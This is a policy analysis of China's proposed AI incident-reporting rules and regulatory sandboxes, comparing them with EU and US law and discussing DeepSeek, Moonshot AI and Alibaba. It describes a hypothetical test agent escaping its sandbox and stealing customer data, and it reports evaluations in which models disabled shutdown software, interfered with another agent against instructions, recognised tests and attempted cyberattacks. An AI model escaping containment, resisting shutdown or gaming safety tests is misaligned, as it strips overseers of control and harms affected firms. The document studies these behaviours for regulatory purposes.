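
Wang wanted companies to disclose risks promptly and to report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. For example, the AI agent that pays a company's suppliers might misread an invoice and pay the wrong firm, which is a risk. A flaw in the accounting software that lets an outsider change the account numbers is a vulnerability, and a theft that uses the flaw is an incident.

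Chinese law already requires companies to report many vulnerabilities and incidents, but officials wrote those duties for computer networks, not AI. The law requires companies to disclose very little about risks.

| What a company knows | Who tells whom | Main rule in force |
|---|---|---|
| A risk | The developer would tell the public or its customers | No general duty for AI |
| A vulnerability | The maker of the product tells MIIT and, where necessary, users | 2021 provisions: two days |
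| An incident | The operator of the network tells the authorities, and users if data laws require it | 2025 measures: one to four hours |

### Risks

A company that files a chatbot with officials gives them its own security assessment before launch. No rule requires it to publish the results, and few companies do so voluntarily. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The developers had published safety results for 31 of them, but only nine by the time of launch. They may have tested others privately.

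The data laws also require little disclosure of risks. Under Article 29 of the Data Security Law, a company must monitor for risks and fix defects immediately, but it has to tell users and the authorities only after an incident. Article 57 of the Personal Information Protection Law goes slightly further, requiring a company to notify the authorities and the people affected when personal data has leaked or might leak. The company doesn't have to notify those people if it has effectively prevented harm, unless the authorities require it to.

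A mandatory version of Wang's proposal would have to specify what companies publish. If a developer disclosed that its agent paid the wrong firm in one of every 200 tests, a customer could decide to have a person approve each payment. Publishing instructions for defeating the agent's safeguards would mostly help attackers. A regulator could require companies to publish failure rates but send it those instructions in confidence.

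### Vulnerabilities

MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued provisions on vulnerabilities in network products in July 2021. The provisions cover hardware and software and took effect on 1 September that year. Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, list different duties for companies that supply a product, companies that use it and people who find its flaws.

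Suppliers have the heaviest duties, under Article 7. A supplier that learns of a possible flaw must immediately verify it, assess the harm and arrange a repair. It must send the details to MIIT's vulnerability platform within two days. It must also warn users who need to install an update or take other precautions, including manufacturers that use the product in their own products. If the flaw is in another company's component, the supplier must tell that company.

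Article 8 requires network operators, which run networks or provide services through them, to verify and repair flaws in their own systems. They do not have to report these flaws to MIIT. The legal guide by Yin and colleagues extends the two-day reporting deadline to operators, but Article 8 contains no such duty, and Duan and Xie do not list one. Many AI companies are both operators and suppliers, so their duty to report a flaw depends on whether it is in something they provide to others. Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law imposes a similar reporting duty on suppliers of products and services, but without the two-day limit.

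The provisions encourage but do not require outsiders who find a flaw to tell the supplier and the state databases. In practice, the government can still pressure them to report. Chinese media reported in December 2021 that MIIT had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its vulnerability platform. The company had reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, to the American foundation responsible for it, but had not promptly told the ministry. Wang's promise to "push" companies could work the same way without a new legal duty.

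Under Article 9, anyone who finds a flaw normally has to wait until the supplier has a remedy before publishing it. If they think it necessary to publish earlier, they must assess the flaw with the supplier and report to MIIT and the police ministry, which decide on publication. They may not give undisclosed details to any foreign organisation or individual other than the supplier.

This ban conflicts with Wang's offer to cooperate internationally on vulnerability notices. If a Chinese laboratory's model found a flaw in French hospital software, the laboratory could tell the French manufacturer but not France's cybersecurity agency. Governments could exchange the information themselves. 凤凰网 reported that China and the United States agreed in September to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

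It is also unclear how far the provisions apply to AI models. A bug in the program that runs an agent is an ordinary software vulnerability. A prompt that makes a chatbot ignore its safety training is harder to classify, and the developer may have no reliable fix. A model's tendency to deceive its testers may be dangerous even if no outsider can exploit it, so it fits better under risk disclosure.

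### Incidents

The duty to report cybersecurity incidents comes from Article 27 of the Cybersecurity Law (Article 25 before the 2025 amendment). The CAC set out the details in measures that took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to domestic and foreign operators of networks in China, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025).

Article 12 of the *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, translated into English by China Law Library, defines an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems or their data and has a negative effect on the country, society and economy. The cause can be a human act, an attack, a vulnerability, a technical fault or a natural disaster. The procedures do not mention AI, but an AI agent that damaged a network could cause such an incident.

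Operators must report incidents in the top three of four severity levels. An incident has to meet only one of the thresholds below, which come from Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) and *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide by Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO.

| Measure of harm | Relatively major | Major | Particularly major |
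|---|---|---|---|
| People whose personal data leaks | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Direct economic loss | 5 million yuan | 20 million yuan | 100 million yuan |
| Complete outage of critical infrastructure | 10 minutes (Mayer Brown) or 30 minutes (JETRO) | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Views of illegal content placed on a hacked site | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |

Mayer Brown states that a leak or theft of "important data", an official category of sensitive data, also puts an incident at the "relatively major" level or higher, regardless of how many people are affected.

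| Who has the incident | Who must receive the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical information infrastructure | The authority that protects its sector, and the police | 1 hour |
| Central Party or government department | Its own cyberspace office | 2 hours |
| Any other operator | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours |

For incidents in the top two levels, the receiving authority must alert the national CAC within half an hour if critical infrastructure is involved and within an hour otherwise. The CAC's answers to journalists show that these limits bind the authorities, and that companies have one or four hours to report. JETRO's table instead applies the shorter limits to operators.

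The first report must cover the organisation and systems involved, when and where the incident happened, its type and severity, the harm so far and the response. The operator must also send a preliminary analysis of the cause, the likely further harm and any clues about the attacker. If it does not have these details in time, it can send them later, but the guides give different deadlines. Mayer Brown says "promptly", China Law Library says 24 hours, and JETRO says 72. Meeting the 24-hour limit would probably satisfy all three. After dealing with the incident, the operator has 30 days to submit a full review of the causes, the harm, who was responsible and the lessons.

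The official reporting form, which JETRO reproduces, has boxes for cyberattacks, equipment failures and breaches of operating rules, but none for AI. It also has boxes for potential security risks and for ordinary incidents, the lowest severity level, so a company could use it to report a near miss voluntarily.

The measures require reports to the authorities but do not require anyone to publish them. Users learn of an incident only if another law entitles them to be notified or the company chooses to tell them.

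Article 14 of the 2023 generative AI measures is narrower. It requires providers to stop and report illegal content, and to act against and report anyone who uses the service for illegal activities, but it sets no deadline. It addresses illegal outputs and misuse by people, so it does not clearly cover an agent that breaks into a system without anyone asking it to.

### A test agent on another company's server

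Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou is testing an unreleased agent on a Monday morning. At 9:00 the agent escapes its test environment through a flaw in the isolation software. It guesses a password, enters a Shanghai retailer's server, and copies the personal data of 1.2 million customers. The retailer notices the intrusion at 10:00. The laboratory finds it in its own logs at 11:00, and at noon tells the company that sold it the isolation software.

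| Company | Duty | Latest time |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Report a relatively major incident to the Shanghai cyberspace office | Monday, 14:00 |
| Retailer | Report the suspected crime to the police | Promptly |
| Retailer | Notify the data protection authority and, unless it has prevented harm, the customers | No fixed hour |
| Seller of the isolation software | Send the flaw to MIIT's platform | Wednesday |
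| Laboratory | Repair the flaw in its own systems | Promptly |
| Retailer | Submit a full review | 30 days after dealing with the incident |

If the victim were a power company and the affected server were part of critical infrastructure, the company would have to tell its sector's authority and the police by 11:00. If the laboratory had written the isolation software for its own use, it would probably not count as a supplier, in which case nobody would have to report the flaw to MIIT.

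The laboratory's duty to report the intrusion is uncertain. An operator must report when it has an incident, and the laboratory could argue that the intrusion harmed the retailer's network, not its own. Regulators could reply that the definition of an incident covers harm from software faults and does not clearly exclude harm to another company. The safest course would be to report to the Zhejiang cyberspace office by 15:00, four hours after discovering the intrusion.

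No reporting rule clearly requires the laboratory to warn the retailer, although that warning may be more useful than the official reports. Under the measures, operators must make their security and maintenance contractors report incidents to them, but the laboratory is not the retailer's contractor. The retailer may therefore report a theft by an unknown hacker while the laboratory has logs showing that its agent committed the theft.

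Small changes to the facts would have removed more of these duties. If the agent had copied the data of 40,000 people and caused little financial loss, the incident would normally have fallen below the four-hour reporting threshold, but the retailer would still have had to notify the data protection authority. If the agent had copied only product designs that did not count as important data, the retailer would not have had to notify that authority either. If the server had been in Singapore, the retailer would not have had to report under the Chinese measures unless it also ran a network in China or served users there.

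If the password had stopped the agent, there would have been no reportable harm, so the laboratory would not have had to tell anyone that its agent had escaped a test and attacked another company. A retailer that had not noticed the attempt could not have reported it either.

Chinese law also imposes no general duty to report a dangerous capability found before release. Suppose the laboratory's tests showed that the agent could break into most company networks without help. The laboratory could keep using the agent internally without telling the CAC. If the agent found specific flaws in other companies' software, the 2021 provisions would encourage the laboratory to report those flaws, but not the agent's ability to break into networks.

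### Rules in Europe and the United States

The European Union, California and New York have incident-reporting duties written specifically for AI. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*). New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

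| Rules | Trigger | Deadline for telling authorities | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2025 measures | Harm to networks or data above a threshold | 1 to 4 hours | No publication required |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | No publication of incident reports required |
| EU, high-risk systems, once the postponed rules apply | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread violations | No publication of incident reports required |
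| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Safety frameworks, reports at launch, and a yearly anonymised summary of incidents from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Developers' safety frameworks |

China's deadlines are the shortest, but they come from general cybersecurity policy and are strict even by that standard. Daily Security Review's *China Tightens Cyber Rules, Forcing One-Hour Reporting for Major Incidents* compares them with the EU's general cybersecurity directive, which requires an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. A short deadline helps officials contain an attack, but is less useful for explaining why a model misbehaved, which may take weeks of studying its training and logs.

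A "serious incident" in the EU involves death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. California's "critical safety incidents" include a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Such deception counts even if it causes no harm, so the definition can cover some near misses.

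The Hangzhou laboratory might not have to report under either law. Nobody was hurt, so California's requirement would depend on whether the agent had deceived its developer and how much risk that revealed. The EU Act exempts testing done before a developer puts a model on the market. The Chinese measures would probably produce the quickest report of the theft, but it would come from a retailer that may not know an AI agent was involved.

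California does more about dangers found before release. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they launch a new frontier model. China could adopt the same approach without defining every kind of AI incident, because developers would report their assessments whether or not any harm had occurred.

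An industry scheme most closely matches the Hangzhou case. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco, introduced a reporting framework in August. Members must report cases where AI systems access other organisations' systems without authorisation, including near misses, and preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions, permissions and credentials. The framework binds only members, but Chinese regulators could borrow its definitions.

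### Could reports help state hackers?

The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* described the duty to report flaws within two days as controversial when the 2021 provisions came out. A supplier may not have a fix ready by then, and users around the world may still be exposed. Officials who receive the details could use them for espionage. Duan and Xie's list of databases for voluntary reports includes one run by China's information security evaluation centre, which Western researchers have linked to the Ministry of State Security.

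Some evidence suggests that this happens. In its 2022 *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft found that Chinese state hackers were using a growing number of previously unknown flaws and judged that the increase probably reflected the first year of the new provisions. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced how reports sent to MIIT could reach the security ministry through other agencies and their partners. Neither publication proved that a specific mandatory report had led to an attack. Chinese hackers also found flaws in other ways, including through their own research.

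MIIT could take a short warning within two days and collect the full technical details once users have an update. Central reporting lets a ministry warn hospitals and power companies that use the same vulnerable software, and other governments also keep some flaws secret for intelligence purposes. But neither is a reason for the state to need full details before a fix exists.

The danger is smaller for much of what Wang wanted companies to disclose. Knowing that a model deceived its testers would be of little help in breaking into a foreign network. A report on the Hangzhou incident would be more sensitive, because it could describe the flaw in the isolation software. An AI law could require companies to report a model's behaviour quickly while restricting who sees the details of unpatched flaws.

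### Penalties and candour

Companies may disclose less if a report can lead to a fine. According to JETRO, the amended Cybersecurity Law also allows fines of up to 1 million yuan for each individual responsible for the most serious breaches. An engineer who reports an escaped AI agent may therefore be giving evidence against a manager or himself.

Under the 2025 measures, operators that hide, delay or falsify reports face heavier penalties if serious harm follows. Those that had reasonable protections, followed their emergency plans, limited the damage and reported on time may receive a lighter penalty or none. The CAC also runs a hotline, 12387, that outsiders can use to report incidents a company might prefer to hide.

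This protection is weaker than it looks, because authorities decide whether to grant leniency, based partly on how well the company contained the harm. A company that made an honest mistake but failed to limit the damage cannot rely on it. Promising leniency for reports of near misses would have little downside, since no one has yet been harmed and regulators could still punish reckless conduct they discovered in other ways. Without such a promise, companies may not report near misses, which are the easiest incidents to conceal and the ones regulators most need to know about to prevent an accident.

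### Open-weight models

A company that runs its model on its own servers can see at least some of what users do with it, but the developer of an open-weight model usually cannot, because users run their own copies. The OECD's *Open-Source AI Agents Cause Security Breaches and Financial Harm in China* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident database, lists data breaches, credit card theft and hijacked accounts involving open-source agents such as OpenClaw. The original developers may learn of such cases only from the news.

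A rule requiring the developer to report every incident involving its model would therefore be unworkable. But the developer can report what it does know, including its own test results and the flaws that users report to it, and the company that deploys the model can report incidents. The 2021 provisions already divide duties in a similar way. Suppliers must keep a channel open for reports of flaws and store the records for at least six months, while operators are responsible for their own systems.

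This division works less well for individuals who run agents on home computers. They may not recognise an incident or know where to report it, and the developer has no list of people to warn. The developer can publish a notice and a fixed version, but attackers can read the notice too, and many users will keep the old copy.

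## Regulatory sandboxes for different sectors

According to National Business Daily, Wang's plan for AI sandboxes included four stages (application, testing, use and exit), a "risk buffer" (风险缓冲方案) arranged in advance, and more room for trial and error. He did not say which fields would get a sandbox or which rules officials might relax.

Companies in a regulatory sandbox often test their products on real-world data, and officials can use the lessons in later rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority started the trend about ten years ago with a sandbox for financial technology. Engineers also use "sandbox" to mean an isolated computer environment, such as the one Kimi K3 got around in August, but a regulatory sandbox does not necessarily include such isolation.

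### The four stages

Suppose a company has an AI system that looks for tumours in chest scans and wants to try it in three hospitals.

| Stage | What the regulator decides | In the hospital trial |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Who may enter, which rules to relax and for how long | One system, three hospitals, 12 months |
| Testing | What to measure and which result stops the trial | 2,000 scans, with a radiologist also reading each one; stop if the system misses more than 5% of tumours |
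| Use | How many people the product may affect and who can overrule it | Up to 10,000 patients; a doctor signs every report |
| Exit | Whether to approve, extend or end the trial, and what happens to users and data | Normal approval, another six months, or withdrawal and deletion of patient data |

The system misses eight of the 200 tumours in the 2,000 test scans, or 4 per cent, so the trial moves on to patients. In ordinary use, it misses 66 of 1,100 tumours, or 6 per cent, because one hospital has older scanners that produce poorer images, and the trial stops. A regulator that had skipped the trial in ordinary use would have approved the system.

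Wang did not define the risk buffer. In this trial it could include insurance that pays injured patients quickly, a radiologist on call, and a plan for returning to the old procedure within a day. The regulator would also have to decide who pays if the insurance runs out. It can exempt a company from a fine or an approval rule while keeping the company liable to patients. If it waived that liability too, injured patients would have to cover their own losses from an experiment they may not have chosen.

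At the application stage, officials must also check that they have the power to relax the rule. Diagnostic software of this kind must be registered as a medical device under a State Council regulation, so neither the NDRC nor a city health office could waive this. Under the Legislation Law, the State Council can suspend parts of its own regulations for a set period and area, and the national legislature can do the same with laws. Ministries have more freedom with their own rules. The CAC and its partner agencies could exempt a trial from the filing duty in the generative AI measures, but not from the Personal Information Protection Law. The NDRC can support a sandbox, but other bodies control most of the rules an AI company would want relaxed.

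### What the Five-Year Plan says

The outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan says that "new regulatory models such as 'sandbox regulation' and trigger-based regulation will be explored" (Euclera's English translation). This appears in the chapter on emerging and future industries, alongside promises of legislation on biopharmaceuticals, intelligent driving and the low-altitude economy. The plan's section on AI governance calls for algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment but does not mention sandboxes. Wang therefore took a tool that the plan lists for new industries in general and promised it for AI.

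In March 2026 Miao Wei, a former head of MIIT, had already called in *People's Daily* for a sandbox model for AI products, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). He also wanted several departments to share an emergency system for AI, with regular drills.

The previous Five-Year Plan called only for "inclusive and prudent" supervision of new industries, which means giving new businesses time to develop and intervening in proportion to the public risk. The legal scholar Liu Quan (2022), in *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑*, warned that such flexibility can leave companies unsure what regulators will do. He proposed formal trials, protection for honest mistakes and stronger checks on officials. A sandbox with written conditions is one way to give companies rules they can rely on.

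Under trigger-based regulation, by contrast, officials set risk thresholds in advance, leave a company alone while it stays below them, and act in steps once it crosses one. Huang Boping and Qin Xuanzi (2026) explain how this would work for electric cars in *技术平权视角下适应新业态发展的新型监管方式研究*. Their thresholds would cover accidents, complaints, product defects and intellectual property infringements. A company that crossed one would first get a warning, then a deadline for repairs, and then a recall or a penalty.

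Huang and Qin of the Beijing Party School would use sandboxes for new technology whose risks nobody knows yet, such as advanced automated driving or solid-state batteries, and triggers for mature products already in wide use. An AI agent that answers a bank's customers could start in a sandbox and later move to a trigger of, say, five serious complaints per 10,000 conversations.

Triggers depend on companies reporting honest figures. Chinese law has no general duty to report AI incidents, so a company that did not report its agent's mistakes would stay below the threshold. Triggers are also a poor defence against rare disasters, because the first event to cross the threshold may be the one that officials most wanted to prevent.

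### Trials in finance, cars and machinery

The People's Bank of China, the central bank, began its financial technology trials in Beijing in December 2019 and announced the first six projects the following month. Banks and the card network UnionPay led all six. The trials later spread to other cities. Applicants publish a statement describing the product, its risks, how they will compensate customers and how they will end the service if it fails. The trials are the closest Chinese precedent for Wang's risk buffer, but participants still have to obey existing financial law, so they mainly gain closer contact with the regulator rather than relief from rules.

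The car safety sandbox that the State Administration for Market Regulation and other agencies announced in 2022 is further from the British model. It offers deeper safety tests of new technology in cars already on the market. Companies apply voluntarily, and they benefit mainly by finding a defect before it causes accidents and a recall.

In 2025 the same regulator set up a pre-market sandbox for special equipment, a legal category that includes boilers, lifts and pressure vessels. Under the regulator's notice, *关于试行特种设备安全沙盒监管制度的通告* (2025), a manufacturer enters when it seeks a licence for a new material, technology or process that either departs from the safety specifications, or is not covered by them and could seriously affect safety. The steps are application, an eligibility check, a trial in real conditions at a fixed time and place, a technical review, a licensing decision, and termination.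 Of the Chinese schemes, this comes closest to what Wang described, because it has a clear entry test and can end in permission to sell.

Some trials work like sandboxes but aren't called that. On 15 December 2025 MIIT approved China's first two car models with Level 3 automation, in which the car drives itself under set conditions but a person must be ready to take over. 环球网's *中国自动驾驶迎来历史性突破,首批L3级车型获准上路* (2025) reports that one model may drive itself in traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 kilometres an hour, and the other in Beijing at up to 80. Both must stay in a single lane on designated stretches of motorway or urban expressway.

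Those limits reduce the harm a mistake can do, and officials can check whether the companies follow them. An expert quoted by 环球网 expected data from the trial to improve standards on data security and product approval. But Li (2025) reported in *China pilots L3 vehicles on roads* that analysts still saw unresolved problems with liability, infrastructure and commercial use.

Cities also run their own trials. Xiamen's draft rules for self-driving vehicles (2026) have three steps: road testing, demonstration trips with people or goods, and demonstration operation as a transport business. Three offices need to agree, even for this one product in one city. The industry bureau coordinates the work and checks whether vehicles have national approval, the transport bureau oversees the businesses, and the traffic police issue temporary plates and handle accidents.

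Local experience with sandboxes for AI models is more limited. Beijing's AI data training base published results from its regulatory sandbox in April 2024. Such a sandbox can help a developer find lawful ways to train on sensitive data, but it reveals little about how the finished model behaves.

### A proposed sandbox for generative AI

The most detailed Chinese proposal of 2026 is *Construction of Regulatory Sandbox for Generative AI*, by Luo and Hong, who teach or study law at China University of Political Science and Law. It appeared in Zhejiang University's journal but is separate from the Zhejiang draft law.

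Luo and Hong think both usual approaches to new technology have failed. Strict rules can stifle a product before anyone understands it, and letting an industry grow first means regulators act only after the damage is done. They expect a sandbox to lower the risks for developers, improve regulation and protect consumers. They also warn against using one sandbox for all AI, because AI projects vary so much by field and setting. Their design therefore covers only generative AI.

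They suggest that the national legislature could authorise the sandbox, either by passing a decision or by including it in a comprehensive AI law. They prefer both routes to relying on experimental local legislation in a reform pilot zone. A national basis gives companies a stronger guarantee, since a later dispute would be decided under national rules rather than a city's commitments.

To enter a sandbox, a project would have to be genuinely innovative, mature enough to test, in the public interest and intended for the Chinese market. Officials would also consider whether it raised risks that needed regulatory attention, and would favour small companies. Favouring small companies could conflict with the maturity requirement, because a small company may need the sandbox to finish its product.

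During testing, exemptions would vary with time, setting and type of user. A writing tool for adult volunteers might get a broad exemption for three months, while a tutoring chatbot for children might get a narrow one or none. Companies would have to disclose information and stay in contact with the regulator throughout the test.

When a company leaves the sandbox, the regulator would choose one of five outcomes. The company would then have to properly handle the data and personal information it had collected and write a report with the regulator. For generative AI, a careful exit rule would have to cover the trained model as well as the stored data, because deleting a volunteer's conversations from a server does not remove what a model has already learned from them.

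### The European sandboxes

The EU AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, either its own or one shared with other states. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but the amendments of July 2026 moved it to 2 August 2027, so the EU was still setting up much of its system at the time of Wang's announcement.

| Question | EU AI Act | Luo and Hong's proposal |
|---|---|---|
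| Legal basis | EU regulation | Decision of the national legislature, or an AI law |
| Preference at entry | Small companies and start-ups | Small companies |
| Relief from rules | No administrative fines under the Act for companies that follow the plan and official guidance in good faith | Exemptions that vary with time, setting and type of user |
| Record at exit | Official report that can help prove compliance | Joint report by company and regulator |

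Companies remain liable for damage to other people during European sandbox trials. Zhang Guangwei (2024) criticizes the lack of relief from this liability in *欧盟人工智能监管沙盒制度的功能、局限及其启示*, along with loose incentives and incomplete rules on data. He recommends that China set separate goals for each industry, define participants' responsibilities and improve the exit rules. Keeping companies liable seems better for the public. If developers find this too expensive, insurance can spread the cost while still compensating injured people.

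Ruschemeier (2024), in *Thinking Outside the Box?*, also finds weaknesses in the European provisions when she measures them against a sandbox's two purposes, promoting innovation and helping regulators learn. Other countries offer no settled model to copy. Lü Yue, Chen Xu and colleagues (2026), in *静态到敏捷*, compared AI sandboxes in nine countries and found that they differed in legal authority, the limits of regulation and governance. They describe the design of AI sandboxes as still exploratory.

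### Do companies and regulators benefit?

*Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) reviews a decade of experience with financial sandboxes. The available evidence suggests that sandboxes benefit the companies that take part, but it does not show how they have affected regulation more broadly or whether the resulting products help anyone else.

British application figures show that companies value a place in a sandbox. In the first four rounds, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) received 276 applications and accepted 102, or 37 per cent, according to *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026). The FCA's *Theme 4* reports that applications rose from 52 in 2024/25 to 142 in 2025/26. A new "supercharged" sandbox, which gives companies data, advanced chips and software for testing AI, received 132 applications and supported 23 firms.

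These numbers measure demand, and companies have good reasons to apply whether or not the public gains, since entry brings free advice and may impress investors. To show what it learned from a trial, a regulator could publish the rule it doubted beforehand, the results, and the change it made afterwards. It would also have to publish failed trials, because a record of only successes would serve mainly as advertising.

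China's evidence has a similar gap. Huang and Qin strongly recommend sandboxes but acknowledge that they studied only the electric car industry and that quantitative evaluation is scarce. They leave open whether their conclusions hold for AI. The NDRC has another reason to want independent evaluation. It is also responsible for spreading AI through the economy, so it may be tempted to count every product that leaves a sandbox as a success.

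### General models, large companies and temporary rules

Sector sandboxes suit products with a narrow use. A regulator can restrict a self-driving car to certain roads, or a tool that reads medical scans to three hospitals, and knows roughly what failure looks like. But a hospital, a bank and a power company may all use the same general-purpose model. A medical trial could measure how many tumours the model misses without revealing that it breaks into other systems when it has network access. Such a trial would probably not have exposed the behaviour that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

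Wang's plan for agencies to recognise one another's regulatory results could make this worse. A bank regulator might accept the health authorities' finding that a model was safe, even though they had tested it only on medical scans. It would be sensible to test the underlying model once for dangers that cross sectors, including deception and unauthorised access, and then test each product in its own field. Sector regulators could share the results of the first test but would still have to do the product tests themselves.

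Open-weight models are hard to withdraw when a sandbox trial ends, because a company can remove its software from three hospitals but cannot recall downloaded copies. A trial of such a model would have to take place before the developer publishes the weights, with access limited to selected testers.

Large companies may also take most of the places. They have lawyers to write applications and money for insurance, and, judging by the central bank's first six projects, Chinese officials may start with institutions they know. The risk buffer could make it even harder for small companies to enter. A deposit of 10 million yuan would be trivial for Alibaba but could exclude a start-up that wanted to test its product on 50 people. Regulators could scale the deposit to the number of people at risk, or pay for shared insurance. If Allen is right that participants benefit, unfair selection would matter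 more, because the companies left outside would face the ordinary rules and stronger competitors.

Temporary exemptions can also last much longer than planned. Xiamen's 2026 draft still relies on national rules for testing self-driving vehicles that ministries issued in 2021 "for trial implementation". Those rules set conditions for tests and did not simply remove safeguards, but they were a trial arrangement and were still in use about five years later. Officials will find it hard to end an exemption once a company has customers and staff who depend on it, and cities that compete for AI companies may not want to try.

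A fixed end date would help if the ordinary rules then returned automatically unless the regulator published its reasons for an extension. The legislature can already suspend parts of a law only for a limited time, but Wang's promised exit procedures would have to set a time limit for any relaxation of ministry rules.

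## What the plan would mean for DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba

凤凰网 (Phoenix), drawing on a Bloomberg report, wrote that the new system would cover Chinese developers including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Wang Ruomeng did not name any AI company in the published accounts of his remarks, and 财新网 (Caixin) reported the same plans for a law and standards without mentioning any of the three.

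The prediction is reasonable, because all three companies build large models and sell access to them, and a standard for the whole life of an AI system would almost certainly cover them. But Phoenix grouped them as rivals of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is not a legal category. What the companies would have to do can only be inferred from Wang's wording, the existing rules and the scholars' drafts.

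### The companies and their models

DeepSeek is a start-up that publishes the weights of its models and charges for access through an API, which lets other companies' software use the models. In September 2026 it released V4.1-Flash under a licence that allows anyone to use it commercially, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026). DeepSeek also announced that from 14 September it would send all requests for its larger V4 Pro model to V4.1-Flash, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. It updated the new model on 17 October.

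Moonshot AI put the weights of its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The earlier K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* also advertises a consumer assistant, a coding agent, API access and a service that starts round-the-clock agents with one click.

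Alibaba is a much larger company, with online shops and a cloud computing business. On 16 November it launched Qwen4-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, and kept the weights closed. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) describes this as a change from earlier Qwen flagships. Customers use the model through Alibaba's cloud service (TechNode, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window*, 2026). Alibaba still releases the weights of smaller models, including, in December, one designed to run on users' own machines (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026).

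### Safety work and outside tests

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, to test the August version of V4 Pro. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the two agreed on the fee in advance and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The testers used the model through an API and did not examine its inner workings. They assessed cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control.

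In all five areas, the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the strongest open and closed models. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It was much safer than the version from April. But its protections were easier to defeat. When the testers kept adapting their attacks, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails, which are extra protections around the model, raised its scores under attack by 18 to 47 points.

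Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested DeepSeek's October model without funding or special access from the company. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Reuters report, describes 34 evaluations of how the model behaves as an agent. In one long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. Both groups also tested whether a model would let someone shut it down.

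| Tester and model | Condition | Cases in which the model disabled or rewrote the shutdown software |
|---|---|---|
| Fangcun AI, V4.1 Flash-1017 | Warned that shutdown was imminent | 39% |
| Fangcun AI, V4.1 Flash-1017 | Told explicitly to allow shutdown | 2% |
| Concordia AI, V4 Pro 0813 | No guardrails | 40% |
| Concordia AI, V4 Pro 0813 | With guardrails | 12% |

The two tests had different designs, so the similar figures of 39 and 40 per cent may be a coincidence. The large drops within each test are more informative because they suggest that clear instructions and guardrails prevent most of this behaviour. Companies that build agents on DeepSeek's model can add these protections, but careless ones may leave them out.

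Both groups warned that the models often seemed to notice when they were being tested. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had almost none of this awareness a few months earlier. It is hard to tell which way this skews the results, because a model may behave better when it suspects a test, or it may resist shutdown because it has concluded that the scenario is fictional and nothing is at stake.

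Moonshot's K3 had a more worrying result in July, when Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests of its hacking ability. In the first, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the engine behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, but never managed to run code of its own choosing. The strongest American models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

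The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a path for the attacker. K3 could therefore threaten small, poorly protected companies, but the test doesn't show that it could break into a well-defended one.

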